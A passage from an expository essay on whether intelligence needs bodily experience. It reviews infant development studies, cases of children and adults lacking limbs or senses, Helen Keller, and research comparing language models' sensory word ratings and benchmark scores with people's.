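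*The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) added memory and social life to the list of changes. But some of what babies learn by crawling seems tied to crawling. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière cite an experiment in which babies had to find toys in a large space, and new walkers did as badly as new crawlers. Similarly, Kretch and Adolph found in *Cliff or Step?* (2013) that experienced crawlers refused to go over a high drop, while new walkers of the same age often stepped off it (an experimenter caught them). If crawling had taught babies that drops are dangerous in general, they should not have to learn it again when they start to walk.

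The advantage of moving early may also fade. Oudgenoeg-Paz's own group found that the age at which children began to crawl and walk did not predict their spatial memory at ages four and six, although the amount they explored did. Exploring included playing with blocks and nesting cups as well as moving around. Another study cited in the review linked early movement to visual memory in adulthood, so the long-term evidence is mixed.

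### Mittens that stick

In 2002, Amy Needham and colleagues gave three-month-olds who could not yet grasp objects practice at handling them. They put Velcro-covered mittens on the babies and gave them light toys covered in matching Velcro, so any toy a baby swatted stuck to its hand. Parents ran the game for ten minutes a day over two weeks. In a four-minute test afterwards, the trained babies reached for toys seven times on average and untrained babies five times, according to van den Berg and Gredebäck's *The sticky mittens paradigm* (2020).

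A 2010 follow-up by Libertus and Needham seemed to confirm that the babies' own actions were responsible. Babies with sticky mittens went from 12 to 30 percent of the time spent reaching and grasping, while babies whose parents moved the toys for them went from 5 to 12 percent. Van den Berg and Gredebäck point out that the mittens group was already reaching twice as much before the training. Reaching increased by a similar factor in both groups, about two and a half.

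Later research gave less support to training with sticky mittens. Williams, Corbetta and Guan (2015), in *Learning to reach with "sticky" or "non-sticky" mittens*, trained 24 babies and compared them with 13 who had no training. Only the babies with non-sticky mittens made significantly more contact with toys they were looking at than the untrained babies. Needham's group suggested that prickly Velcro might have discouraged the sticky-mitten group. Corbetta and colleagues replied in *Bare fingers but no obvious influence of prickly velcro* that touching the Velcro had no such effect in their data, and that Needham's studies lacked important controls.

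The most careful test so far is *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022). "Pre-registered" means the researchers published their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They randomly assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to sticky mittens, to watching a parent move the toys, or to no training. Across all three groups, the share of time spent reaching and grasping rose from 4.0 to 9.7 percent, and the type of training made no detectable difference. The mittens group averaged about 90 minutes of practice instead of the 140 that ten minutes a day would give, but leaving out babies with less than an hour did not change the results. Libertus had also reported the earlier benefit.

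There is better evidence that mittens help babies understand *other people's* reaching. In a standard test, a baby repeatedly watches someone reach for a teddy bear and ignore a ball. An experimenter then swaps the toys' positions. Babies tend to look longer at things they did not expect, so if they look longer when the person now reaches for the ball, they presumably thought the person wanted the bear. Six-month-olds do look longer at this reach, but three-month-olds ordinarily don't. In a 2005 experiment by Sommerville, Woodward and Needham, three-month-olds did so after 200 seconds with sticky mittens. Van den Berg and Gredebäck judge this type of effect consistent across studies. Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, tested 80 nine-month-olds and found that practice with a tool also improved their understanding of what another person was trying to do.

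It is odd that the training has so little effect on reaching but a reliable effect on understanding reaching. One explanation is that babies learn from what they see while wearing the mittens. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff, in *Exploring infant action processing*, note that a baby who acts more also sees the action more often, so it could learn from the sight and not from the movement. Another explanation is that babies already understand much of this, but the usual test is too hard for them. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) tested 152 babies who could not yet reach and had no training. These babies expected a person to take the direct route to an object, as long as touching the object made something happen to it.

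In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) then explained why three-month-olds fail the standard test. They first ran it with toys that changed colour when the person touched one. After the toys swapped places, the babies looked for an average of 22.00 seconds when the person reached for the other toy and 22.02 seconds when the person reached to the other place. A person who always reaches for a bear on the left might want the bear or whatever is on the left, and the babies had no way to tell which. So the researchers showed other babies a person who followed the bear from place to place, or one who always reached to the same place whatever was there. These babies learned which goal the person had. Babies did not make such inferences when the person's movements were passive.

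The babies had drawn a conclusion about an action they couldn't perform. Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, reached a similar view by reanalysing data from 650 babies in eight papers. The most important factors were whether the action visibly changed something and whether it clearly revealed the person's goal. First-hand practice may still help, but the understanding of goals doesn't seem to come from it.

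### What babies know about objects before they can reach

Psychologists use the term core knowledge for the basic grasp of objects, space, number and agents that babies show before they can speak. Much of the evidence about objects comes from measuring how long babies look. In *Object Permanence in 3½- and 4½-Month-Old Infants* (1987), Renée Baillargeon let babies watch a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. She then put a box in its path. The screen hid the box as it rose, then either stopped where the box should have blocked it or swung through the full half circle, because the experimenter had secretly removed the box. The four-and-a-half-month-olds looked longer at the seemingly impossible full swing, even though they had already lost interest in that movement. So did the three-and-a-half-month-olds who had lost interest fastest.

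Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues tested even younger babies in *Origins of Knowledge* (1992). Babies of two and a half months watched a ball roll behind a screen, where a barrier stood in its way. They looked longer if the screen rose to show the ball on the far side of the barrier. Four-month-olds, however, did not look longer when a falling ball appeared in midair with nothing supporting it. Babies seem to expect solid things not to pass through each other well before they expect unsupported things to fall. They also seem to have early expectations about number. Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen and added a second doll as they watched. The babies looked longer if the screen dropped to reveal only one.

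Piaget thought that babies of this age didn't know a hidden object still exists, because they don't search for it until about eight months. His defenders can say that looking longer is not the same as knowing. Marshall Haith argued in *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition?* (1998) that a baby might be reacting to a mismatch with a lingering visual trace, without any belief about a hidden box. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) found that babies who had not first grown bored with the drawbridge preferred the full swing anyway, presumably because it contains more movement. But in Baillargeon's control experiments, which had no box in the way, babies showed no such preference. The rolling ball result is also harder to explain by movement, since the ball ended up at rest in both events.

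Another Piagetian objection is that real knowledge should guide what a baby does. Baillargeon's supporters can answer that young babies know where the toy is but can't yet plan to remove a cover. Munakata and colleagues tested this answer in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (1997). They taught seven-month-olds to retrieve a toy by pulling a towel or pressing a button. The babies did it more often when they could see the toy through a transparent screen than when an opaque one hid it. They could carry out the plan, so hiding the toy must have caused some of the difficulty. However, Hood and Willatts (1986) showed five-month-olds an object, held their hands, switched off the lights and let go. The babies reached to where they had last seen it.

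These experiments suggest that young babies' knowledge of hidden objects is real but weak. It affects where they look and, in easy conditions, where they reach, but it isn't enough for a full search. Acting may well strengthen this knowledge. If so, Piaget was right that babies learn a lot about objects by handling them, but wrong about when they start to know about them.

A baby of three and a half months has been awake for roughly 900 hours and has spent many of them watching people and things move. It has also moved its eyes and head to choose what to look at. So these findings don't show that babies could do without senses. They fit both LeCun's view that children learn a lot by watching before they can act and the view that some of the knowledge is innate.

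### Growing up without crawling, walking or arms

Around 1960, thousands of children were born with short or missing limbs because their mothers had taken the drug thalidomide during pregnancy. The Montreal psychologist Thérèse Décarie studied the mental and emotional development of 22 such children in the 1960s. Most of them understood that a hidden object still exists, and searched for it about as well as other children their age. Piaget thought babies learn this by grasping, turning and uncovering objects, so by his account children who could do little of this should have been far behind.

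A follower of Piaget can answer that these children used the movements they could make. A child without arms can pick up a toy with its feet, push it with its chin or suck on it, and Piaget's theory doesn't require arms. This is a fair defence, but it weakens the theory. If feet or a mouth work as well as hands, and a few clumsy attempts work as well as thousands of skilled ones, then thinking doesn't depend much on the kind or amount of movement.

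Spinal muscular atrophy is a better test of the role of crawling and walking. This inherited disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. In the intermediate form, type 2, most children can sit but cannot crawl or walk. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière review three experiments on children with type 2, aged 20 to 37 months. None had ever crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair.

| Task | Children with the disease | Result, against healthy children of the same age |
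|---|---|---|
| Find an object under one of several cups after the tray has turned half a circle | 12 | No difference |
| Find an object that has moved out of sight among three places | 14 | Better |
| Understand words for spatial relations, in French | 12 | No difference |
| Use such words | 12 | Better, especially for "in front of" and "behind" |

With only a dozen children in a group, the study could have missed a modest difference where it found none. But if spatial thinking required experience of moving around, these children should have done badly, yet they did better than the others in two of the tasks.

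The children who found reaching difficult did not necessarily do better because they understood space better. Rivière and Lécuyer report in *The C-not-B error* that the healthy children tended to search at the last hiding place they had seen. When the experimenters changed the time between hiding the toy and letting the child respond, the healthy children did much better. They had apparently been grabbing too soon, which is less tempting for a child who has difficulty reaching.

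The advantage in language may have a social cause. A child who can't fetch a ball from behind the sofa has to ask an adult to do it, which makes the word "behind" very useful. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest that such children might get from other people the information that most children get by exploring. Silver and Sutton might count this as learning from action, even without crawling, since the child says something and observes what the adult does.

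They had also missed only part of the usual experience of sensing and moving. They could see, hear, touch and reach, and the disease usually appears between 6 and 18 months, after a period of more ordinary movement. More recent results are less encouraging. *Children with SMA should be monitored for cognitive function* (SMA News Today, 2023) describes a comparison in which six of seven children without symptoms had average cognitive scores, but only seven of 11 who already had symptoms did. The groups were too small to prove much, and one of the 11 had seizures, which can impair thinking whether or not a child can move.

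*Typical Action Perception and Interpretation without Motor Simulation* (2016) reports eight experiments by Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza on adults born with absent or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation between individuals, these adults recognised, predicted and remembered arm movements as efficiently as people with typical arms. Someone born without arms should have trouble understanding arm movements if, as some theories hold, people understand another person's movements by silently imitating them in the parts of the brain that control their own.

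The participants without typical arms even shared a common illusion. People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its true position, but not if that would put the arm in an awkward posture. Psychologists had taken this as a sign that viewers were using their own experience of having arms. These participants must have learned what arms can do in some other way, most likely by watching them. This counts against the idea that understanding an action means re-enacting it, at least for arm movements. It doesn't show that someone who had never moved at all could understand movement.

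### Colour without sight

John Locke thought that people born blind could not understand colour. In his view, they might learn from others that marigolds are yellow, but only as an isolated fact. Marina Bedny's group tested this in a 2021 study led by Judy Kim, which Trott summarises in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. The researchers asked blind and sighted adults what colour various things usually are, and how likely two examples of the same thing are to match in colour.

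Sighted people agreed with each other more about the specific colours, but the two groups did equally well on the second question. Both judged that two bananas or two fire engines are more likely to be the same colour than two pairs of trousers. They also gave similar reasons, such as that fruit has its colour by nature and that a fire engine has to be easy to see. Some of the blind participants thought that polar bears are black in order to absorb heat. The fur isn't black (though the skin underneath is), but this is sensible reasoning about what colour does.

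If the blind participants had simply memorised what people told them, we would expect the opposite pattern. It is easy to tell someone that bananas are yellow, but few people ever explain that two bananas are more likely to match in colour than two pairs of trousers. Kim and colleagues also asked about invented objects, and the two groups again made similar inferences. The blind adults must have worked out much of what they knew about colour from more general knowledge of plants, animals and people's purposes.

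This is good evidence that a person can reason well about something, in this case colour, without the sense that detects it. However, the participants had all their other senses, and their general knowledge may have come partly from handling objects such as bananas and trousers. Evidence that people can reason well without several senses at once would have to come from a different case.

### Helen Keller

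Helen Keller has become a standard example in arguments about AI, often as proof that language is enough for intelligence. Born in 1880, she lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months. She kept her senses of touch, taste, smell and balance, and could still feel warmth, pain, vibration and where her limbs were. Before the illness she had learned to walk and picked up a few words, including "wah-wah" for water.

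Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived in March 1887, when Keller was six. A month later, Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other, and Keller understood that the finger movements named the water. Keller later earned a degree from Radcliffe College and wrote books. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, points out that the breakthrough joined a word to the feeling of water. A text-only model, by contrast, relates one word to another.

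Before the pump, Keller had almost no language and communicated by signs of her own, such as acting out cutting and buttering bread when she wanted some. Yet she could already plan, by any definition based on function. In *The Story of My Life* (1903), she describes discovering what a key is for and locking her mother in the pantry. Soon after Sullivan arrived, Keller locked her in a room and hid the key under a wardrobe. Keller later wrote in *The World I Live In* (1908) that before Sullivan came, "I did not know that I am." That sounds like strong support for the idea that language creates thought, but her earlier planning is evidence against it.

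Keller's case does not fully support either side of the debate. She could plan using touch, movement and very few words, and language then greatly extended her thinking, although she remained blind and deaf. People can therefore reach an advanced level of education without sight or hearing, at least if they had both early in life. We cannot tell from her case whether language would have been enough for someone who also lacked touch.

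Laura Bridgman, whom Samuel Gridley Howe taught in Boston from 1837, had even fewer senses. Scarlet fever destroyed her sight, hearing, sense of smell and most of her sense of taste when she was two. She still learned to read and write by touch, and studied arithmetic and geography the same way. But touch is the sense that works most closely with movement, so anyone who thinks that thought begins with handling things could cite both women as examples.

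### What no human case can test

Nobody has grown up with no senses at all, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Touch and the sense of one's own body begin to work before birth. A baby without them couldn't feel hunger or pain and would need constant medical care to survive. Even if such a person survived and never showed any sign of thought, they would also have had no way to receive language, so we could not tell whether the lack of senses or the lack of language was the cause.

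Failure to develop an ability could also have a purely biological cause. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of kittens shut for their first few months. When they reopened the eye, the kittens were nearly blind in it, because most cells in the visual part of the brain no longer responded to that eye. Other inputs can take over part of a living brain if its usual inputs are missing during a critical period. A neural network that has never received images isn't damaged in this way, and engineers can add images later.

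When animals succeed at a task without the relevant experience, the result is hard to apply to machines because evolution has already supplied some of the ability. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks so that they had never seen one object hide another. The chicks became attached to an object, as chicks normally do to their mother. The object then disappeared, and the chicks had to choose between two screens, only one of which could be hiding it. *Intuitive Physical Reasoning about Occluded Objects by Inexperienced Chicks* (2011) reports that the chicks went to that screen.

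A chick can apparently hatch with some idea of how solid objects take up space. If human babies have a similar start, a child who can hardly move still benefits from hundreds of millions of years of movement by its ancestors. A network that begins with random weights would have to get the same knowledge from its training.

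## What models trained on text know about the perceived world

The blind adults who reasoned well about the colours of bananas and trousers could draw on their other senses. A text-only model has no senses, so whatever it gets right about colours, sounds or textures, such as which of two shades is lighter, must come from what people wrote. When it gets something wrong, the text may have lacked the information, the model may have failed to learn it, or the researchers may have asked in the wrong way. For this reason, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* describes its results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains.

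### Colours and directions

Colour scientists arrange colours in a three-dimensional space where distance roughly matches how different two colours look, so orange is closer to red than to blue. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared this space with the vectors for colour words from BERT and similar text-trained models. They found that the distances between the vectors partly matched the distances in colour space, and that the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

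A model could have this structure without being able to connect any word to an actual colour. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a few examples would supply the connection. They gave GPT-3 the names of a few colours, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue content, and asked it to name colours that weren't on the list. They did the same for directions, using small grids of typed characters. The largest version of GPT-3 often gave the right word. It did much worse when the researchers matched the words to the examples at random, so it was relying on what it had already learned about how the words relate to each other.

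Bender and Koller's octopus could not pick out a coconut because it had never seen one labelled. Patel and Pavlick's result suggests that an octopus that had read enough would need to see only a few labelled objects to identify many of the others. Their result for directions is more convincing than their result for colours, because many web pages list colour codes next to their names, and GPT-3 may have memorised some.

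The study of six modalities extended this approach to other senses. It asked GPT models how similar the two stimuli in each pair were, and compared their answers with people's. The answers correlated in all six datasets, and the models' answers about colours reproduced the colour wheel.

### Comparing a model's ratings with people's

Most of the recent evidence comes from word ratings. Psychologists have asked people how strongly they experience what a word stands for through each sense and with each part of the body, and the average ratings are called sensorimotor norms. The largest set in English, the Lancaster norms, covers about 40,000 words and comes from 3,500 people. Each word is rated from 0 to 5 for six senses (the usual five and interoception, the sense of the body's internal state) and five parts of the body. Researchers can give a model the same instructions and compare its ratings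 with the human averages.

Here are invented ratings of four words for touch and hearing:

| | Touch: people | Touch: model | Hearing: people | Hearing: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| velvet | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| lemon | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| thunder | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| justice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The simplest comparison takes one sense at a time and asks whether the model puts the words in the same order as people do. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

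$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of words and $d$ is the difference between a word's two ranks. For touch, the model has swapped velvet and lemon. Two words are therefore out by one rank each, and ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. For hearing, the order is the same and ρ = 1, even though the model rated justice too high. A correlation of 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

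The other comparison, representational similarity analysis, uses the ratings for all the senses together. It treats each word's ratings as a point and measures the distance between every pair of points. People's ratings put velvet at (5, 1) and lemon at (4, 0), a distance of 1.4, while velvet and thunder are 5.7 apart. Four words make six pairs, and the rank correlation between people's six distances and the model's is 0.83. This method can show whether the model groups words as people do, for example by placing velvet near lemon and far from thunder.

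A model's score means little without a human benchmark, because people don't agree perfectly with each other either. If two groups of people correlate at only 0.5 on taste, a model that scores 0.5 is doing as well as anyone could expect.

### Feelings, senses and movements

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini. They used 4,442 words from the Lancaster norms that also appear in the Glasgow norms. The Glasgow norms, from 829 people, cover nine features. The team left out two, a word's familiarity and the age at which people learn it. The other seven don't directly concern sensing or moving, and include how pleasant, exciting or big a thing is and how easy it is to imagine. The team used all 5,553 Glasgow words for these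 seven.

The models received nearly the same instructions as people. At first they kept answering that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the team asked how strongly "human beings" experience each thing. Each model rated every list four times.

For most of the Glasgow features, the models' average ratings correlated with people's at above 0.5, and GPT-4 reached 0.93 for pleasantness. Correlations were significantly lower for the senses and for movement. Xu and colleagues then tested, for each feature, whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence of lower agreement.

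| | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Features not about sensing or moving | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movements | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The decline from the top row to the bottom is the study's main finding, but all six successes on senses and movements were GPT-4's. On touch, GPT-4's ratings agreed with the average person's more than people's ratings agreed with each other, even though GPT-4 had never touched anything. This is easier than it sounds, because one person's ratings are noisy and a model's are steadier. Still, GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini all failed to do it.

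In the similarity analysis, the OpenAI models matched people only slightly less well on the senses than on the Glasgow features, but much less well on movement. The Google models matched people much less well on both than on the Glasgow features, with no significant difference between the senses and movement. PaLM also failed to return ratings for several lists of words, so some of its low scores may reflect trouble with the task.

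Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may have been hardest because writers seldom describe it, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. Better text would help with the first problem. The questions may also be partly to blame, because it isn't obvious what it means to experience a flower "using actions from the torso", which is roughly what the raters had to judge. On a separate set of human ratings that included grasping, GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm in the Lancaster norms, so the model does have some useful knowledge about hands.

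*Psycholinguistic Word Features* tested another group of language models and also found that they matched people significantly better on the Glasgow norms than on the Lancaster norms, so the general pattern doesn't depend on Xu and colleagues' choice of four models.

### Whether pictures made the difference

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues used this difference to estimate what pictures contribute. They first measured how strongly people's ratings on each feature correlate with their ratings for sight. Ratings for ease of imagining correlate strongly with those for sight (0.69), while ratings for taste barely correlate with them. If training on images helps, the models trained on images should have the largest advantage over the text-only models on the features most closely tied to sight.

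The newer models tended to improve more on features that were more strongly linked with sight. The strength of that link accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 across the 18 features, and about 26 percent for Gemini over PaLM. This is better evidence than a higher score for GPT-4 alone, because it also tests where the improvement should occur.

But GPT-4 was also newer and probably much larger, and it improved on things that pictures don't show. On taste, GPT-3.5 agreed with people far less than people agreed with each other, while GPT-4 agreed with them about as much as another person would. Xu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, and found that it performed comparably to GPT-4. They mention this as support for their main finding, but it also suggests that a good enough model can reach GPT-4's level without pictures.

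Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*. They asked four OpenAI models to rate 3,611 words from the Lancaster norms on six senses. GPT-4 could take in images, while GPT-4o, which was probably similar in size, could also take in sound and video. The table leaves out the smallest model, GPT-4o-mini. The last column gives the average correlation between two random groups of ten people.

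| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Interoception | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4 on hearing and much worse on sight, though it should have done better on both if the kinds of input were what mattered. Both models did as well as groups of people on taste and smell, which neither could sense. The human benchmark is a little low, because an average of ten people is noisier than the full average that the models had to match. The models also tended to give higher ratings than people and to spread them over more senses. For "teatime", GPT-4o gave taste 4.4 and touch 2.9, while people gave 2.7 and 1.3.

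Lee and colleagues tested whether the models' ratings simply reflected which words appear in similar contexts. They compared differences in the ratings with differences between word vectors computed from text. The correlation was weak for the models (0.14 to 0.17) and about the same for people (0.14).

A later version of the study covered 21 models. The best models correlated with people at 0.58 to 0.65. Multimodal models beat text-only ones in five of seven comparisons, which is some evidence that pictures help, but with so few comparisons the result could be luck.

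Pictures may add little because they contain much of the same information as text. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) tested this in *Seeing What Tastes Good* by comparing language models with networks trained only on images and networks trained on both images and text. They checked whether the networks' internal vectors could be used to predict things people say about objects, such as that a rose is red, smells sweet and is a flower. The image-only networks did about as well as the language models, even on facts about what an object is for. Networks trained on both did slightly better than the language models.

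A program can guess from a photograph that a rose smells sweet once it has been told that a few other flowers do, because roses look like other flowers. Text-trained vectors would allow the same guess, since people write about roses much as they write about other flowers. So the result supports both LeCun's view that a machine can learn a lot by watching and his opponents' view that a machine can learn much of the same from text.

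### Newer models

Xu and colleagues collected their GPT-4 ratings in May and June 2023, so the model they tested is very old by the field's standards. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, including colour, touch, sound, the rater's own movement, emotion and morality. Larger models did better, and the best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.87 between groups of people.

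That leaves a gap of about 0.1. Movement is only one of the 14 features, so the average could hide a weakness there. Chlapanis and colleagues report that the sensory ratings of two fairly small versions of Google's Gemma 3 remained far below the human level. We can't tell from these results whether the largest models have the same weakness.

The same models did very badly at another task, which was to list the first properties or situations that an abstract noun brings to mind. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups: sensing and moving, emotions and internal states, social life, and associations with other words. They measured whether models and people used each group for the same nouns. Across 293 nouns, no model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while the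 estimated figure for two groups of people was 0.97. Models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned fewer feelings. Larger models did not do reliably better.

The models' lists resembled each other's much more than they resembled people's. The training that turns a model into an assistant caused part of this, since models that had only been pretrained were moderately closer to people. The 0.97 figure also makes the gap look wider than it would be for an individual, because it compares averages over many people. One person's four answers would match those averages much less closely.

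For the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78 percent of the human benchmark when they rated the words and 32 percent when they listed properties. So a model may have learned that people connect a word with a feeling and still not list that feeling, just as a person who knows that people connect justice with anger may define justice without mentioning anger. If we judge thinking by what it does, whether the model can use the fact when a problem requires it matters more than whether the model lists it.

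### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

The difference between the two tasks suggests that models may have more information about the senses than their answers show. Researchers can check this by giving a model a little extra training. If it then improves a lot on words that were not in that training, it probably already had most of the necessary information.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words, with 11 ratings for each word, and tested it on 1,572 others. The training raised the rank correlation between the model's pattern of similarities and people's from 0.19 to 0.72. For "shouter", the original model's ratings were fairly flat, whereas the trained model's peaked at hearing and the mouth, as people's do.

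Training on Dutch words raised the score for English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than which English words go with which numbers. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved the model's English ratings for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

The training examples contained a few thousand words and some numbers, which could not have taught the model what a shouter does, so it must have known that already. The training probably taught it how people use the scale. A comparison with an earlier study supports this. Lee and colleagues had tested the same version of GPT-4o-mini as Wu and colleagues, on words from the same norms, and its ratings for sight correlated with people's at 0.33. The correlation was −0.08 in Wu and colleagues' test, which used different words and differently phrased instructions. The model's knowledge of what things look like can't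 have changed between the two studies, so a single low score is weak evidence that a model lacks such knowledge.

This argument has two limits. GPT-4o-mini had trained on images, so some of the knowledge the extra training brought out may have come from pictures. A text-only model would make a cleaner test. The improvement was also uneven. The score for taste rose only from 0.36 to 0.56, perhaps because most words get a taste rating close to zero, which leaves a model little to learn from.

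Chlapanis and colleagues found signs of unused knowledge inside the two Gemma models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into simpler features, each active for a limited range of inputs. For most of the 14 things people had rated, they found a feature whose activity correlated with the human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. Some of these features followed people's ratings more closely than the model's own answers did. They searched through many features for the best match, which makes high correlations easier to find. But when they increased the activity of the best feature for the senses, the model listed more properties related to sensing and moving, so the feature seems to affect what the model writes.

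*Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, by Sophie Wang, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung, reported a related result for text-only models in October 2025. They gave a model the caption of a picture or a sound and told it to imagine seeing or hearing what the caption described. The instruction brought the model's internal vectors closer to those of a separate network trained on images or on sound. A short instruction can't add information about what a scene looks like, so the model must have been able to infer this from the caption and what it had read. The imagined scene may be wrong, since a caption that mentions a dog on a beach leaves open where the dog is standing.

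### Questions with right answers

How closely a model's word ratings match people's may not show how well it can reason about the objects those words name. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a test closer to reasoning, with 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses. The questions included whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, which fruit has the roughest skin, and whether a person's elbows are higher than the hips when the hands are behind the back. All the questions were in words, so models without vision could take the same test.

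In four cases, the researchers could compare a language model with a version of it that had gone on to train on images.

| Language model | Text-only version | Version with images |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | 63.9% |

Training on images raised the score in every pair, but by only 2.3 percentage points on average. The difference between the small and large Qwen2 models was about 13 points, so size mattered much more. These pairs are better evidence about the effect of pictures than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because each model with images was built from a text model of similar size. The models in each pair still differ in more than pictures, since the later training also included more text. The pictures were mostly captioned still images, which may teach less than video would.

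Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score of any model, 69 percent, against 86 percent for a group of graduate students. It did slightly better than the students on hearing, touch, taste and smell (92 percent against 88) but much worse on questions about what things look like (60 percent against 85). The best model on those visual questions was Qwen-Max, which scored 61 percent and which the researchers classed as a text-only model.

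People write far more about what they see than about what they smell, so the models probably did worse on the visual questions because of what those questions asked them to do. The taste questions mostly asked the model to compare familiar foods, and somebody has probably written that coffee is more bitter than corn. Many of the visual questions asked the model to transform a shape. One asked which way the opening of the bottom part faces if you cut the number 3 in half horizontally. The answer is left. No model got it right, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet said the bottom part would open upwards.

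Extra training partly separated the two kinds of difficulty. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on some of their questions and tested it on others. On questions about colour, such as whether burgundy is more purplish than red, its score rose from 57 percent to 100. The students scored only 66 percent on these, so the model had presumably learned which answers the question writers preferred. On shapes, symbols and body positions, the trained model averaged 67 percent, well above its original scores but far below the students' 91 percent. The same training did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models.

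Wu and colleagues also used these questions as an alternative way to train their model to rate words, but it hardly helped. Training on one kind of question about the senses, at least when it is this short, evidently doesn't give a model general knowledge of them that it can use for another kind.

Advocates of embodiment predicted that a model without senses would learn words without really understanding the things they describe. For textures, tastes, smells and sounds, the results count against that prediction, because the strongest models, including Qwen-Max, answered the questions about as well as the students. Most of the other models scored lower, and the weakest got only about half of these questions right. The prediction held up better for space. Yang and colleagues' models could describe what a 3 looks like, but could not reliably work out how it changes when someone cuts or turns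 it. The models trained on pictures had nearly as much trouble, so the failures probably didn't come from having seen too few 3s.

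## Whether models can reason without the abilities infants have

If what infants learn about objects and space is the foundation of later reasoning, a system without it should reason badly, or at least break down on unfamiliar problems. Moravec's paradox suggests that a system would reason well despite being poor at what small children do. To decide between these views, researchers have to measure both kinds of ability in the same system. Most tests of childlike abilities use pictures, so nearly all the results come from multimodal models. A low score can mean that a model doesn't understand objects, or only that it can't see the picture properly.

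### Piaget's stages as an exam

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) based an exam called CoreCognition on Piaget's stages in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*. They chose 12 abilities, assigned each to a stage, and wrote 1,503 questions about images and videos. To test object permanence, for instance, they showed a ball going under one of several cups, moved the cups, and asked where the ball was. They tested 230 models with 11 prompts, and rotated the answer options so that a model could not gain by always choosing the first.

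Of the 30 models whose scores they list, OpenAI's o1 had the highest average.

| Stage | Ability | People | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Seeing where one object ends and another begins | 86% | 79% |
| Sensorimotor | Knowing that an object stays one thing as it moves | 79% | 64% |
| Sensorimotor | Object permanence | 88% | 57% |
| Sensorimotor | Spatial layout | 76% | 61% |
| Sensorimotor | Knowing that a thing can look different without changing | 91% | 88% |
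| Concrete operational | Intuitive physics | 92% | 75% |
| Concrete operational | Working out what someone else can see | 92% | 55% |
| Concrete operational | Knowing that rearranging things doesn't change their amount | 89% | 78% |
| Concrete operational | Knowing which categories include which | 72% | 75% |
| Formal operational | Working out what someone wants | 82% | 88% |
| Formal operational | Mechanical reasoning | 88% | 85% |
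| Formal operational | Tool use | 92% | 98% |

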